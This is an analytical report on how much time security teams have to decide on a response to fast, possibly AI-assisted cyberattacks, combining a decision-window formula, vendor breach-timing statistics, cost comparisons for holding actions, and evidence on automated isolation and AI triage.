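# How much decision time fast AI-driven attacks would leave human defenders

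## What decision time is and how to calculate it

Decision time, in computer security, is the time people have to choose a response to an attack. It begins when they learn of the attack and ends when any response would come too late. In a large organisation, these people usually work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors the organisation's alerts and responds to them. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), which presents the design of an automatic defender, reports that programs usually raise the alerts and scripts carry out the responses, while human analysts judge which alerts are real and choose the response.

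AI agents can leave defenders less time for that human step because they can work through a break-in without waiting for a person. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop, choosing each step from the result of the last. How much time defenders have depends on the speed of the attack, their own delays, and the kind of harm, since they can undo some kinds long after the attacker has finished. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) says that rapid autonomous action can shrink the time for a human response, but that the incidents so far do not establish a measured advantage for attack or defence.

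Even when defenders learn of an attack immediately, their response can depend on whether they are ready to act. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked a flight from Addis Ababa to Rome, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) use the case in *When to Invest in Security* to introduce their model of attack and response times.

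### The formula

The decision window, W, is what remains of the attack's running time after the defender's delays:

W = H − D − A

H is the time from the first hostile act to the point of no return, after which a response can no longer prevent or undo the main harm. D is the detection delay, the time from the first hostile act to an alert that a person or an automatic defence could act on. A is the time needed to carry out the response.

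Suppose an attack reaches the point of no return after 29 minutes, the alert comes after 10 (D), and cutting off the affected machines takes 2 (A). The decision window is then W = 29 − 10 − 2 = 17 minutes. If the attack needs only 27 seconds, the same defender has no window, because the alert arrives more than nine minutes after the point of no return. The defender would have to shorten D and A or make the attack take longer, since deciding faster would not help.

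Those two values of H are the average and fastest breakout times that CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported for criminal break-ins in 2025. Breakout time runs from initial access, the attacker's first foothold on a victim's system, to the first lateral movement, when the attacker spreads from that machine or account to another. Using it as H assumes that initial access was the first hostile act and that breakout is the point of no return. The second assumption is a pessimistic simplification, because an attacker who has reached a second machine has often not yet stolen or destroyed anything important, and the defender may still be able to throw the attacker out. It can be too optimistic, though, when the first machine already holds the valuable data. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's systems, began within four minutes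 of initial access.

Dwell time runs from initial access until the victim detects the intrusion, so it is close to D. It is easy to confuse with breakout time, which is a rough stand-in for H. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the company's incident investigations, reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11. Defenders cannot use dwell time to decide how to respond, because they do not yet know about the intrusion.

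So a slow attack can leave no window either. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of breaches, with entries up to 2016, for incidents with usable times. Among 1,795 cases of hacking or malware they found only four with exact figures both for when data first left and for when the victim discovered the breach. Taking the first theft of data as the point of no return, W was negative in all four, before subtracting anything for the response:

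| Incident | Data first left after | Victim discovered it after |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

Four incidents are far too few to estimate a rate, and defenders who caught an intruder in time may have had no breach to report. But the incidents do show that an attacker can take a week and still leave the defender no decision time.

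A similar formula dates from the 1990s, when Winn Schwartau proposed "time-based security". Under this model, a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it (P > D + R). Schwartau's network example allows 10 seconds for detection, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a place where they can act, and 2 minutes for the repair, or 9 minutes 10 seconds in all. The sum includes no time for deciding what to do, which W makes explicit. W is an upper limit on actual thinking time, because some of the window may pass while an alert sits unread or an analyst is at lunch.

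Designers of nuclear security systems ask how late an alarm can come and still be useful. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text, defines the "critical detection point" as the last detector on an intruder's route at which the guards' response time is shorter than the time the intruder still needs to finish. In the 29-minute example, the response takes 2 minutes, so that point falls just before minute 27. A team that wants 15 minutes to think before responding needs its alert by minute 12.

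Fields differ on when detection ends, which matters when comparing their figures. For the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, detection ends only when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024) state the rule as "no assessment = no detection". In W = H − D − A, detection ends at the alert, so checking whether the alert is real uses up part of the window.

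D and A can also be longer than they look. Boboila and colleagues point out that their detectors run in cycles, so an event that starts and finishes between two cycles may leave no trace. The defender also can't learn that a response has failed until at least one cycle later.

### When checking is worth the wait

The reason to use the 17 minutes instead of responding immediately is that the alarm may be false and the response may be disruptive. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats the choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender must decide when to stop watching and act. The defender's last resort in that model is to block all outside access, which stops both the intruder and the service to customers.

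In an invented example, an alarm has a 0.1 probability of being real, a needless shutdown costs $500,000, and ten minutes of checking would settle whether the attack is real. If it is real, the company has to shut down whether it acts at once or checks first, so the cost of that shutdown doesn't affect the comparison. The expected cost of acting at once is therefore the probability that the shutdown is needless times its cost, or 0.9 × $500,000 = $450,000.

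The expected cost of waiting depends on whether the damage builds up gradually or happens all at once. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the attack is real. If a real attack does $20,000 of damage a minute, the expected cost of a ten-minute check is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000, and the team should check. If a real attack does $10 million of damage all at once, five minutes after the alarm, the expected cost of the same check is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million, and the team should shut down immediately. In the second case, a conclusive four-minute check would be better than either the ten-minute check or an immediate shutdown, provided the shutdown took less than a minute.

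The break-even probability follows from setting the two costs equal. If C is the cost of a needless shutdown and L is the harm that a real attack would do during the check, acting at once is cheaper whenever the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

C / (C + L)

With steady damage, L is $200,000 and the threshold is about 71%. With a single stroke, L is $10 million and the threshold is just under 5%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being real is below the first threshold but above the second, so the answer differs between the two cases.

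Doctors have used the same kind of arithmetic for decades to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on tuberculosis. In one study, clinicians judged hypothetical patients with HIV, and the researchers inferred how probable tuberculosis had to be before the clinicians would treat it. The threshold was about 80% for a stable hospital patient, 3.4% for an unstable one, and about zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis. These thresholds apply to the choice between treating and not treating, rather than between acting now and checking first, but urgency lowers the threshold in both cases.

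The review also found that most physicians, when asked directly, said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from expected harm put the threshold at 2% to 3%. One possible explanation in the review is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. If security staff feel the same way about shutting down a business on a false alarm, they will tend to wait too long, but evidence from clinics cannot establish that they do.

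A check is also only worth running if its result could change the decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* sets this condition for testing a feverish child. By the same condition, a team that would order a shutdown regardless of the result has no reason to run the check.

The shutdown example generously assumes that immediate action prevents all the harm and that checking is conclusive. If a shutdown saved only half of the $10 million, acting at once would cost $450,000 + 0.1 × $5 million = $950,000, almost as much as waiting. If the check were less reliable, the team would incur the cost of the delay and might still dismiss a real attack or shut down unnecessarily.

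### Holding actions

The example so far offers only two choices, and often there is a better one. A holding action is a quick, reversible step, such as isolating a machine or pausing trading, that stops harm while people decide. Suppose that isolating the affected machines for ten minutes costs $10,000 and stops the attack completely. The expected costs become:

| Plan | Damage of $20,000 a minute | $10 million lost at minute five |
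|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Check for ten minutes, then decide | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Isolate the machines, then check | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Isolation is worth trying against the single stroke even if it is unreliable. If it failed one time in five, the expected cost would be $10,000 + 0.2 × $1 million = $210,000, less than half the cost of an immediate shutdown. The case for isolation is much weaker against the steady damage, because isolation that failed more than half the time would be worse than simply checking.

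*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, suggests letting security software take some steps of this kind automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also warns against leaving an intruder active to gather evidence, because the intruder may use the delay to reach other systems.

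If a person must approve the holding action, that approval needs its own time window. If software takes the action automatically, D + A only has to be shorter than H, and a person makes the decision in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls this an "action envelope", in which an accountable person sets beforehand which actions a machine may take at speed, and every action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. This seems right to me, but it doesn't help against an attack that finishes before the first alert.

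Reversible responses have limits as well. Boboila and colleagues classify isolating a machine or blocking network logins as temporary, and deleting an account as permanent. A temporary block does not remove the threat, so an attacker who has stolen a password can get back in if defenders lift the block too early. Keeping the block in place disrupts ordinary work.

### Why averages mislead

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) notes that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, may finish in under five minutes, while the most patient intruders spread over days. An average over that range can suggest that defenders have enough time, even when the most damaging attacks leave them too little. The paper also notes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time.

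If nine out of ten attacks took 32 minutes to reach the point of no return and the tenth took 27 seconds, the average would be about 29 minutes. A defender with D + A of 12 minutes would have 20 minutes to decide in each of the nine slower attacks and no time in the tenth. Staffing the security operations centre for the average window of nearly 17 minutes would be a mistake if the tenth attack were the one that destroyed the company.

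Nuclear safety analysts avoid the problem by working with whole distributions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024), written for the US nuclear regulator, describes the quantity of interest as the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. For a cyber defender, that is the probability that detection, decision and response together take longer than H.

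Real security data are skewed enough for this to matter. In the 150 breaches for which Farhang and Grossklags had exact discovery times, the mean time to discovery was 198 days, and the range was 10 hours to 6 years. About 72% of the breaches were discovered sooner than the mean, because a few very slow cases pulled it up. If attack times are skewed in the same way, most attacks take less time than the mean.

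Subtracting one published average from another is even riskier. CrowdStrike's breakout times and Mandiant's dwell times come from different sets of incidents. H and D may also be linked within a single incident, since a hurried attacker may make more noise and trigger an earlier alert. W is reliable only when all its terms come from the same attack.

Attackers also choose how they attack, so the fast cases could become more common. The IAEA therefore judges a site's defences by the route on which guards are least likely to arrive in time, and treats the whole design as inadequate if protection on that route is inadequate.

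## Break-ins by criminals and spies: what incident reports measure

Most published figures on how long real break-ins take come from companies that sell protection against them. CrowdStrike hunts for intruders in its customers' systems and publishes breakout times. Mandiant, which is part of Google Cloud, investigates break-ins for clients and publishes dwell times, as well as the time that one criminal group takes to hand a victim over to another. Unit 42, the incident-response team behind Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), measures how long intruders take to get data out. The press often quotes these numbers together, but they time different things:

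| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, criminals | Initial access | First lateral movement | Mean of 29 minutes | 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Time to exfiltration | Initial access | Confirmed data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter, median of 2 days | 285 minutes for the fastest quarter in 2024 |
| Hand-off time | First group's access | Second group's access | Median of 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 |
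| Dwell time | Initial access | Detection | Median of 14 days | 11 days in 2024 |

Breakout, exfiltration and hand-off times bear on H, and dwell time on D.

### Breakout time

The average for criminal groups in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) fell every year, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025. The last drop, from 48 minutes in 2024, cut the time by 19/48, or about 40%. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, because 48/29 ≈ 1.65. That figure is easy to misread as a 65% cut in time, which would have brought the average down to 17 minutes.

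Criminals were getting faster long before that. In 2018 their average was 9 hours 42 minutes, according to SecurityBrief UK.

| Year | Average criminal breakout time | Fall since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 582 minutes | |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 83% over three years, or about 45% a year |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 40% |

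So the 2025 fall was steep, but slightly less so than the average yearly fall between 2018 and 2021. This assumes the company calculated the 2018 figure the same way as the later ones, which is uncertain.

An average like this can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to intruders' speed. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) put the 2017 average for all intruders at 1 hour 58 minutes. FedTech's *Cyberattackers Can Cause Damage in the Blink of an Eye* (2019) reports that the company's 2018 figure was 4 hours 37 minutes. The average probably rose because the mix of cases changed, not because intruders became less than half as fast, since speeds varied widely between groups. In 2018 Russian state hackers averaged just under 19 minutes, North Korean ones 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese ones 4 hours and Iranian ones a little over 5 hours.

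Russian human operators averaged a breakout time of about 20 minutes in 2018, so a half-hour breakout does not by itself show that an attack ran at machine speed.

CrowdStrike gives the mean and the fastest case for 2025, but not the distribution. Suppose nine out of ten intruders break out in 20 minutes and the tenth takes 300, for a mean of 48 minutes. If the tenth speeds up to 110 minutes and the others don't change, the mean falls to 29, the same drop as from 2024 to 2025. Defenders would still have the same window as before in nine attacks out of ten. The real distribution may look nothing like this, but this example is consistent with both averages.

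Defenders can even lower the average breakout time by getting better at their jobs. For the 2018 figures, CrowdStrike used intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and could say who was responsible. An intruder whom defenders remove from the first machine never breaks out and isn't counted. If defenders removed every intruder within an hour, only breakouts that took less than an hour would count, and the average would fall without any attacker moving faster. The company acknowledges that intruders move through badly defended networks more quickly, but it expects such differences to even out across many industries and regions. Dark Reading's *Russia – Fastest State Threat in the World* quotes it as accepting that researchers with other data might measure different breakout times.

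The 27-second record is even weaker evidence about typical attacks. The fastest of ten thousand intrusions will usually be faster than the fastest of one thousand, so a company that watches more intrusions should expect to see new records. The record does show that an intruder can spread before anyone has time to read an alert.

The breakout average excludes some of the quickest thefts because the thief doesn't need to move to a second machine. In the four-minute case from 2025, for example, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of a US law firm to give it access to a workstation. The group first tried to send data out 2 minutes 44 seconds later, but a firewall blocked the attempt. At 4 minutes 3 seconds it began sending data out by another route, and it continued until almost 86 minutes after initial access. CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected the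 activity before the theft was complete.

H in this case depends on what the law firm had to lose. If a single client's file was enough to do the main harm, the point of no return could have come soon after minute four, leaving people no time to consider a response. If the harm grew with each folder copied, a response at minute 30 would still have been well worth making, because about two thirds of the copying time remained. The published timeline has no entry for the alert, so W can't be calculated on either assumption. But the phrase "exfiltration in four minutes" makes the case sound more hopeless than it was.

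Thefts of this kind may be becoming more common. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a group that began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The account already had access to the online services that held the data, so again there was no lateral movement to time. Breakout time is therefore a worse guide to H for companies that keep more of their data in such services.

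That publication also now includes automated attacks, while earlier editions covered only intrusions that a person ran by hand. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes this change and reports that intrusions grew about 4%, after 27% the year before. The change makes the two growth rates hard to compare. If the company also adds automated attacks to its breakout average, that average could drop sharply even if no human intruder gets faster.

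### Time to data theft

For an organisation that mainly fears losing data, the time to exfiltration is a better stand-in for H than breakout time. In Palo Alto Networks' full findings, the median time was two days, and 72 minutes describes only the fastest quarter of intrusions. *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the company's blog post announcing the findings, says that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", four times faster than the year before. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* dropped that qualification and presented 72 minutes as the time attackers now need.

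Even for the fastest quarter, "four times faster" makes the change sound larger than it was. Palo Alto Networks also reports that the share of incidents in which intruders got data out within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. The other figures seem to mean that a quarter of intrusions had reached exfiltration by minute 285 in 2024 and by minute 72 in 2025. If so, and if all the percentages refer to the same set of cases, only 6% of the 2024 incidents reached exfiltration between minute 60 and minute 285, so a shift of at most 6 incidents in every 100 would have been enough to bring the quarter mark down from 285 minutes to 72.

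We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how often people would have had time to think. The defender in the earlier example gets an alert after 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes to cut off the affected machines. In 78% of the 2025 incidents, the theft came after an hour or more, so this defender would have had at least 48 minutes to decide. In half of all incidents, the defender would have had about two days. In the remaining 22%, the defender would have had less than 48 minutes, and in some cases possibly no time at all.

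Those are the windows for a defender with very good detection, and most of the victims presumably had worse. The windows also come from the more than 750 incidents that Unit 42 handled, in each of which the victim's own security team had called for outside help. These would not normally include thefts that the team stopped by itself in the first ten minutes or thefts that nobody ever noticed. Leaving out the attacks that defenders caught in time probably makes the sample look faster than attacks in general, while leaving out the unnoticed ones probably makes it look slower, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

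Palo Alto Networks is fairly open about other limits. Its client base has tended to shift towards larger organisations with more mature security, and for some topics it emphasised smaller groups of cases that reveal new trends. It also corrected for two software flaws that had brought in unusually many clients. The company compares "calendar year" 2025 with 2024, but it collected the cases between October 2024 and September 2025, so the 2025 figure presumably leaves out the last three months of the year.

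Encryption for ransom has a different point of no return from theft, because a victim with working backups can undo it. Encryption featured in 78% of the extortion cases that Unit 42 handled in 2025, and about 41% of victims were able to restore their systems without paying. But in 26% of extortion cases, the attackers also got at the backups. Mandiant has seen ransomware groups deliberately target backups and the systems that victims need for recovery. Against such a group, H may end when the backups are lost, and a team that waits for the first encrypted file will act too late.

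### Handing a victim from one group to another

Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand off access to others who carry out the rest of the attack. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time between the first group gaining access and the second group gaining it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that these hand-offs, the only cases the median covers, occurred in just 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

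The 22-second hand-off between criminal groups largely reflects software they prepared beforehand, not how soon the second group starts work. The first group used to sell its access later, on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. The second group can then start work whenever it likes. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the first sign of a person from the second group at work. That group went on to destroy the victim's backups and deploy ransomware.

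For the defender in that case, the 70 minutes mattered far more than any interval measured in seconds, because for most of that time cleaning or isolating one machine might have ended the attack. But the first infection looks like any other minor malware alert. Mandiant advises security teams to treat such alerts as high priority. Responding to every one with a shutdown would do a team a great deal of harm, but isolating a single machine causes little disruption, so this is a good case for a holding action.

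### Faster intruders who stay longer

Breakout time fell in 2025 while dwell time rose. Both can happen because a single intruder can reach a second machine in 29 minutes and then stay hidden for 14 days. The two trends also come partly from different people. Criminals who want a ransom need to finish before someone stops them, and Mandiant describes them as optimising for immediate impact, while spies aim to keep their access. The median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities.

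The median time that intruders stay hidden can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if neither spies nor criminals hide for longer than before. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant attributes most of the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days to espionage and the North Korean workers.

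Dwell time also depends on how the victim finds out. Organisations that detected the intrusion themselves did so after a median of about nine days, Help Net Security reports, compared with 25 days for those that heard about it from an outsider. In 14% of all investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the attackers told the victim. Dwell time then ends because the attack has largely succeeded, so a short dwell time can reflect either good detection or a successful attack. FedTech cites an average of 101 days for 2017, and some of the drop since then may come from extortionists announcing themselves rather than from better detection.

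The victim has no decision window for files that a spy copied before being discovered, however long the spy stayed hidden. But spying usually continues after the discovery, so the victim can still decide what to do about the files that the spy hasn't yet taken. The victim may have hours or even days to decide, if the spy is in no hurry and doesn't notice the investigation.

The longest intrusions are also the hardest to time. Mandiant found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving Brickstorm, a program that maintains hidden access to a network. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, the record of the initial access is gone and investigators may have to guess when the intrusion began.

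### How much of the acceleration AI caused

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft (2026) all say that AI is making attacks faster, and all three sell AI-based defences. That interest may well influence which measurement gets into the headline, as the choice of 72 minutes over two days suggests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The bigger weakness is that measuring the speed of attacks doesn't explain why they got faster.

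CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024, and presents the fall in breakout time as related. But the 89% increase is in the number of attacks, not their speed, and the groups may have used AI for only part of their work. A better test would compare the breakout times of intruders who used AI with those of similar intruders who didn't, in the same year, but the headline figures don't include this comparison.

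Palo Alto Networks' case evidence that attackers use AI is suggestive at best. In one ransomware investigation, the attackers ran scripts across hundreds of systems, and the scripts had unusually thorough comments and other features consistent with AI help. In an extortion case, the criminals' messages were oddly uniform in tone and grammar. The company also ran a simulated attack in which AI helped cut the time to exfiltration to 25 minutes, but this only shows what attackers could do. It acknowledges that much of the attackers' use of AI happens on their own machines, where investigators can't see it.

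Microsoft makes a stronger claim. In its *Digital Defense Report 2026*, published on 1 October, the company says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exfiltrate data, find passwords and move laterally from "days to minutes", according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Microsoft's own summary page repeats that AI is shortening attack timelines but gives no series of measured times.

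Microsoft's starting point of "days" is strange for lateral movement. The average criminal needed less than ten hours in 2018 and 98 minutes in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI agents didn't cause that fall. The claim is more plausible for exfiltration, since the median theft in Unit 42's cases still took two days in 2025. Microsoft is also describing a later period, when attackers had much better AI, so figures that end in 2025 can't refute its claim.

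Mandiant, often cited on the other side, says that it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. That mainly addresses why breaches happen, and an intruder who got in with a stolen password may still have used AI to move faster afterwards. Mandiant's more relevant finding is that attackers gained from AI mostly in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. Much of that work comes before initial access, so saving time on it doesn't shorten breakout or exfiltration.

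A good alternative explanation for the fall in breakout times is that intruders increasingly log in with stolen credentials, which lets them pass for ordinary users. Palo Alto Networks found weaknesses in how accounts and permissions were managed in nearly 90% of its investigations, and says this kind of access lets attackers move faster. The share of CrowdStrike's detections that involved no malware rose from 51% in 2020 to 79% in 2024, while breakout times were falling. But the share reached only 82% in 2025, so stolen credentials explain the earlier fall better than the latest one.

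Between 2021 and 2024, the average criminal breakout time fell by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would have cut it from 48 minutes to 38, but in 2025 it fell to 29. By this crude calculation, the earlier trend accounts for about half of the 19-minute fall. AI could account for the remaining nine minutes, but so could a different mix of cases or a few very slow intrusions that raised the 2024 average. AI's effect could also be larger than nine minutes, because AI may have contributed to the trend in 2023 and 2024, or kept it going when it would otherwise have levelled off.

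On this evidence, AI had little to do with the acceleration up to 2022 but probably contributed to the acceleration in 2025. It may have contributed much more to any change since then, but the yearly averages end in 2025, so they can't show this.

AI can also reduce defenders' thinking time without speeding up any single attack. Palo Alto Networks says AI-assisted attackers can now try to break into hundreds of targets at once, then concentrate on the weak ones. CrowdStrike's threat hunters already send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year, or about 100 a day. If several attacks come at once, defenders lose part of the time they have to decide on each one because they are busy with the others.

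## How quickly security teams detect, decide and act

Much of a defender's decision window can pass while an alert waits for someone to read it. In a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners described in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), on average an alert waited 55 minutes for an analyst to pick it up, and a thorough investigation then took 75 minutes. Even if the alert had come at the moment of initial access, the average criminal intruder of 2025 would have broken out more than an hour and a half before the investigation ended.

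The medians were only 23 and about 45 minutes, so some very slow teams pull the averages up. The survey comes from Prophet Security. The company sells AI that investigates alerts, so it benefits if human investigation looks slow.

### One alert from sensor to isolation

An alert usually comes from a sensor, such as security software on a laptop. In a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 86% said alerts from such software trigger a response from their team, and 77% said their team responds to problems that ordinary users notice (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

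The best controlled measurement of the time from attack to alert is two years old. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, used simulated attacks to test 11 companies that monitor other organisations' systems. According to Palo Alto Networks (2024), one of the companies tested, MITRE measured the time from each step of the attack to a company's first relevant email. Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024) gives an average of 42 minutes. The fastest company, CrowdStrike (2024), averaged 4 minutes.

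The providers knew that a test was under way, so these times are probably shorter than they would be in a real attack. But the average covers every step of the attack, and a defender needs to catch only one early step, so D for the whole attack could be much shorter than 42 minutes.

The alert then waits in a queue for a first look. Arctic Wolf's *2025 Security Operations Report* (2025) gives an average of 7 minutes 5 seconds from receiving a suspicious observation to opening a ticket for investigation, down from 11 minutes 19 seconds two years earlier. Arctic Wolf sells monitoring to more than 10,000 organisations, so alerts probably wait less time there than at a company with four analysts.

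After the investigation, the analyst may have to wait for permission to act, and published figures rarely measure this wait separately. Carrying out the response can take only seconds. In one case from Microsoft, software cut a workstation off from the network 12 seconds after starting the procedure.

| Stage | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack step to first email alert | Mean of 42 minutes, 4 for the fastest provider | MITRE test, 2024 |
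| Observation to ticket | Mean of 7 minutes 5 seconds | Vendor's own data, Arctic Wolf |
| Wait for an analyst | Median of 23 minutes, mean of 55 | Vendor survey, Kohgadai |
| Investigation | Median of about 45 minutes, mean of 75 | Vendor survey, Kohgadai |
| Permission to act | Rarely published | |
| Isolating one machine | 12 seconds | One vendor case, Microsoft |

The slow stages are clearly the ones people carry out. The whole column does not add up to a valid total, because the rows describe different organisations and the second overlaps with the third.

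### The 1-10-60 target

CrowdStrike proposed a target known as 1-10-60, which its *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term "Zero Trust Security"* describes as detecting an intruder within 1 minute, having an analyst assess the activity within 10, and isolating or removing the threat within 60. The aim was to finish before the intruder broke out to other machines.

Few organisations came close to the target. In a survey by CrowdStrike (2021), they took an average of 146 hours to detect an intrusion, 11 to investigate it and 16 to remediate it, or about a week in all. There is no equally direct comparison for 2026, but the typical investigation in Kohgadai's survey still took more than four times the ten-minute target. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) found that 68% of organisations detect attacks on user accounts within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time.

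The target is also out of date. If its three stages run one after another, a team that meets it exactly finishes after 71 minutes, 42 minutes later than the average breakout in 2025.

More recent targets are even slower. Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, told a conference in November 2026 that defenders facing AI-driven attacks need to identify the threat within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours, decide within four hours and act within four to 72 hours. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* also reports that Cashman's team has sometimes begun a partial repair within 20 minutes when it had already installed its tools at the client.

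Four hours may be reasonable for deciding how to rebuild a network but is far too long for deciding whether to isolate a laptop, and a single target for "response time" hides this difference. A team could take a day to remove an intruder completely and still do well if it isolated the affected machines in the first few minutes.

### Automatic isolation

Software can now isolate machines without waiting for a person. Microsoft published a timeline from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team:

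| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opens a malicious file |
| 09:23:20 | Malicious code runs, and two detectors raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | The software decides to isolate the machine |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | The machine is cut off from the network |

The response took 128 seconds, and the software spent 102 of them working out what was happening and what to do.

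Microsoft's headline figure starts at the first alert. If the attack began when the file was opened, D was between 1 and 53 minutes, which could be far longer than the response. The isolation apparently came in time, since Microsoft saw no further malicious activity, but a faster attack could have finished before 09:23.

Automatic responses can work even after an attack's destructive phase has begun. In February 2025, an automatic response stopped ransomware at a shipping company 68 seconds after encryption began, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. Microsoft says automatic disruption stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average.

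Other vendors report similar times. Expel's *Same playbook, different year* (2026) gives an average response time of 13 minutes for serious incidents in which software carries out the fix. ReliaQuest (2026) says its customers contain threats in an average of four minutes with AI and automation. Its press release gives 16 hours as the maximum time for manual containment in one place and as the average in another.

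In 2024 ReliaQuest put the average containment time without automation at 6.3 hours. If 16 hours is the average for 2025, it is more likely that customers automated their easy cases and left the hard ones to people than that manual responders became less than half as fast in a year. If so, the gap between 4 minutes with automation and 16 hours without it greatly overstates how much time automation would save on any one case.

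Microsoft's automatic isolation applies only to workstations. It expires after a set time, and the security team can release the machine sooner, so mistakes are easy to undo. Microsoft says the system has 99% precision, which means about one isolation in a hundred would hit a machine that was not under attack. That error rate seems acceptable for workstations, but probably not for a hospital's main server.

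Attackers may also be able to trigger the defence deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from a SANS Institute research paper that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the new function to disable every user account in an organisation.

### AI-assisted triage

AI can also speed up triage, the work of deciding which alerts need a response. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested this in 2025 with 148 people who work in security operations or incident response. It randomly assigned them to use ordinary tools or an AI investigator made by Dropzone AI. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored data and one about a burst of failed logins.

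| | Time saved with AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 45% | 97% | 86% |
| Failed logins | 61% | 85% | 81% |

These figures come from Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The summary page of Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) instead advertises "22–29% higher accuracy", which doesn't match either row. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* says the larger figure is for identifying the required actions, so the two sets of numbers probably measure different things.

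Random assignment makes this study better evidence than most vendor claims, although Dropzone AI was a partner in the study of its own product. The larger weakness is that the study used only two alerts, so it can't show how analysts would do on a long shift of mostly false alarms. An earlier trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, with 149 novices, found smaller gains of about 26% in speed and 7% in accuracy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) points out that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was unblinded.

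Teams may save the most time by starting investigations sooner. In Kohgadai's survey, teams that use AI said it cut investigation time by about a third on average, or roughly 25 minutes from the 75-minute mean. Language models take three to five seconds per alert, according to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025), so running a model on each alert as it arrives could also remove most of the 55-minute wait.

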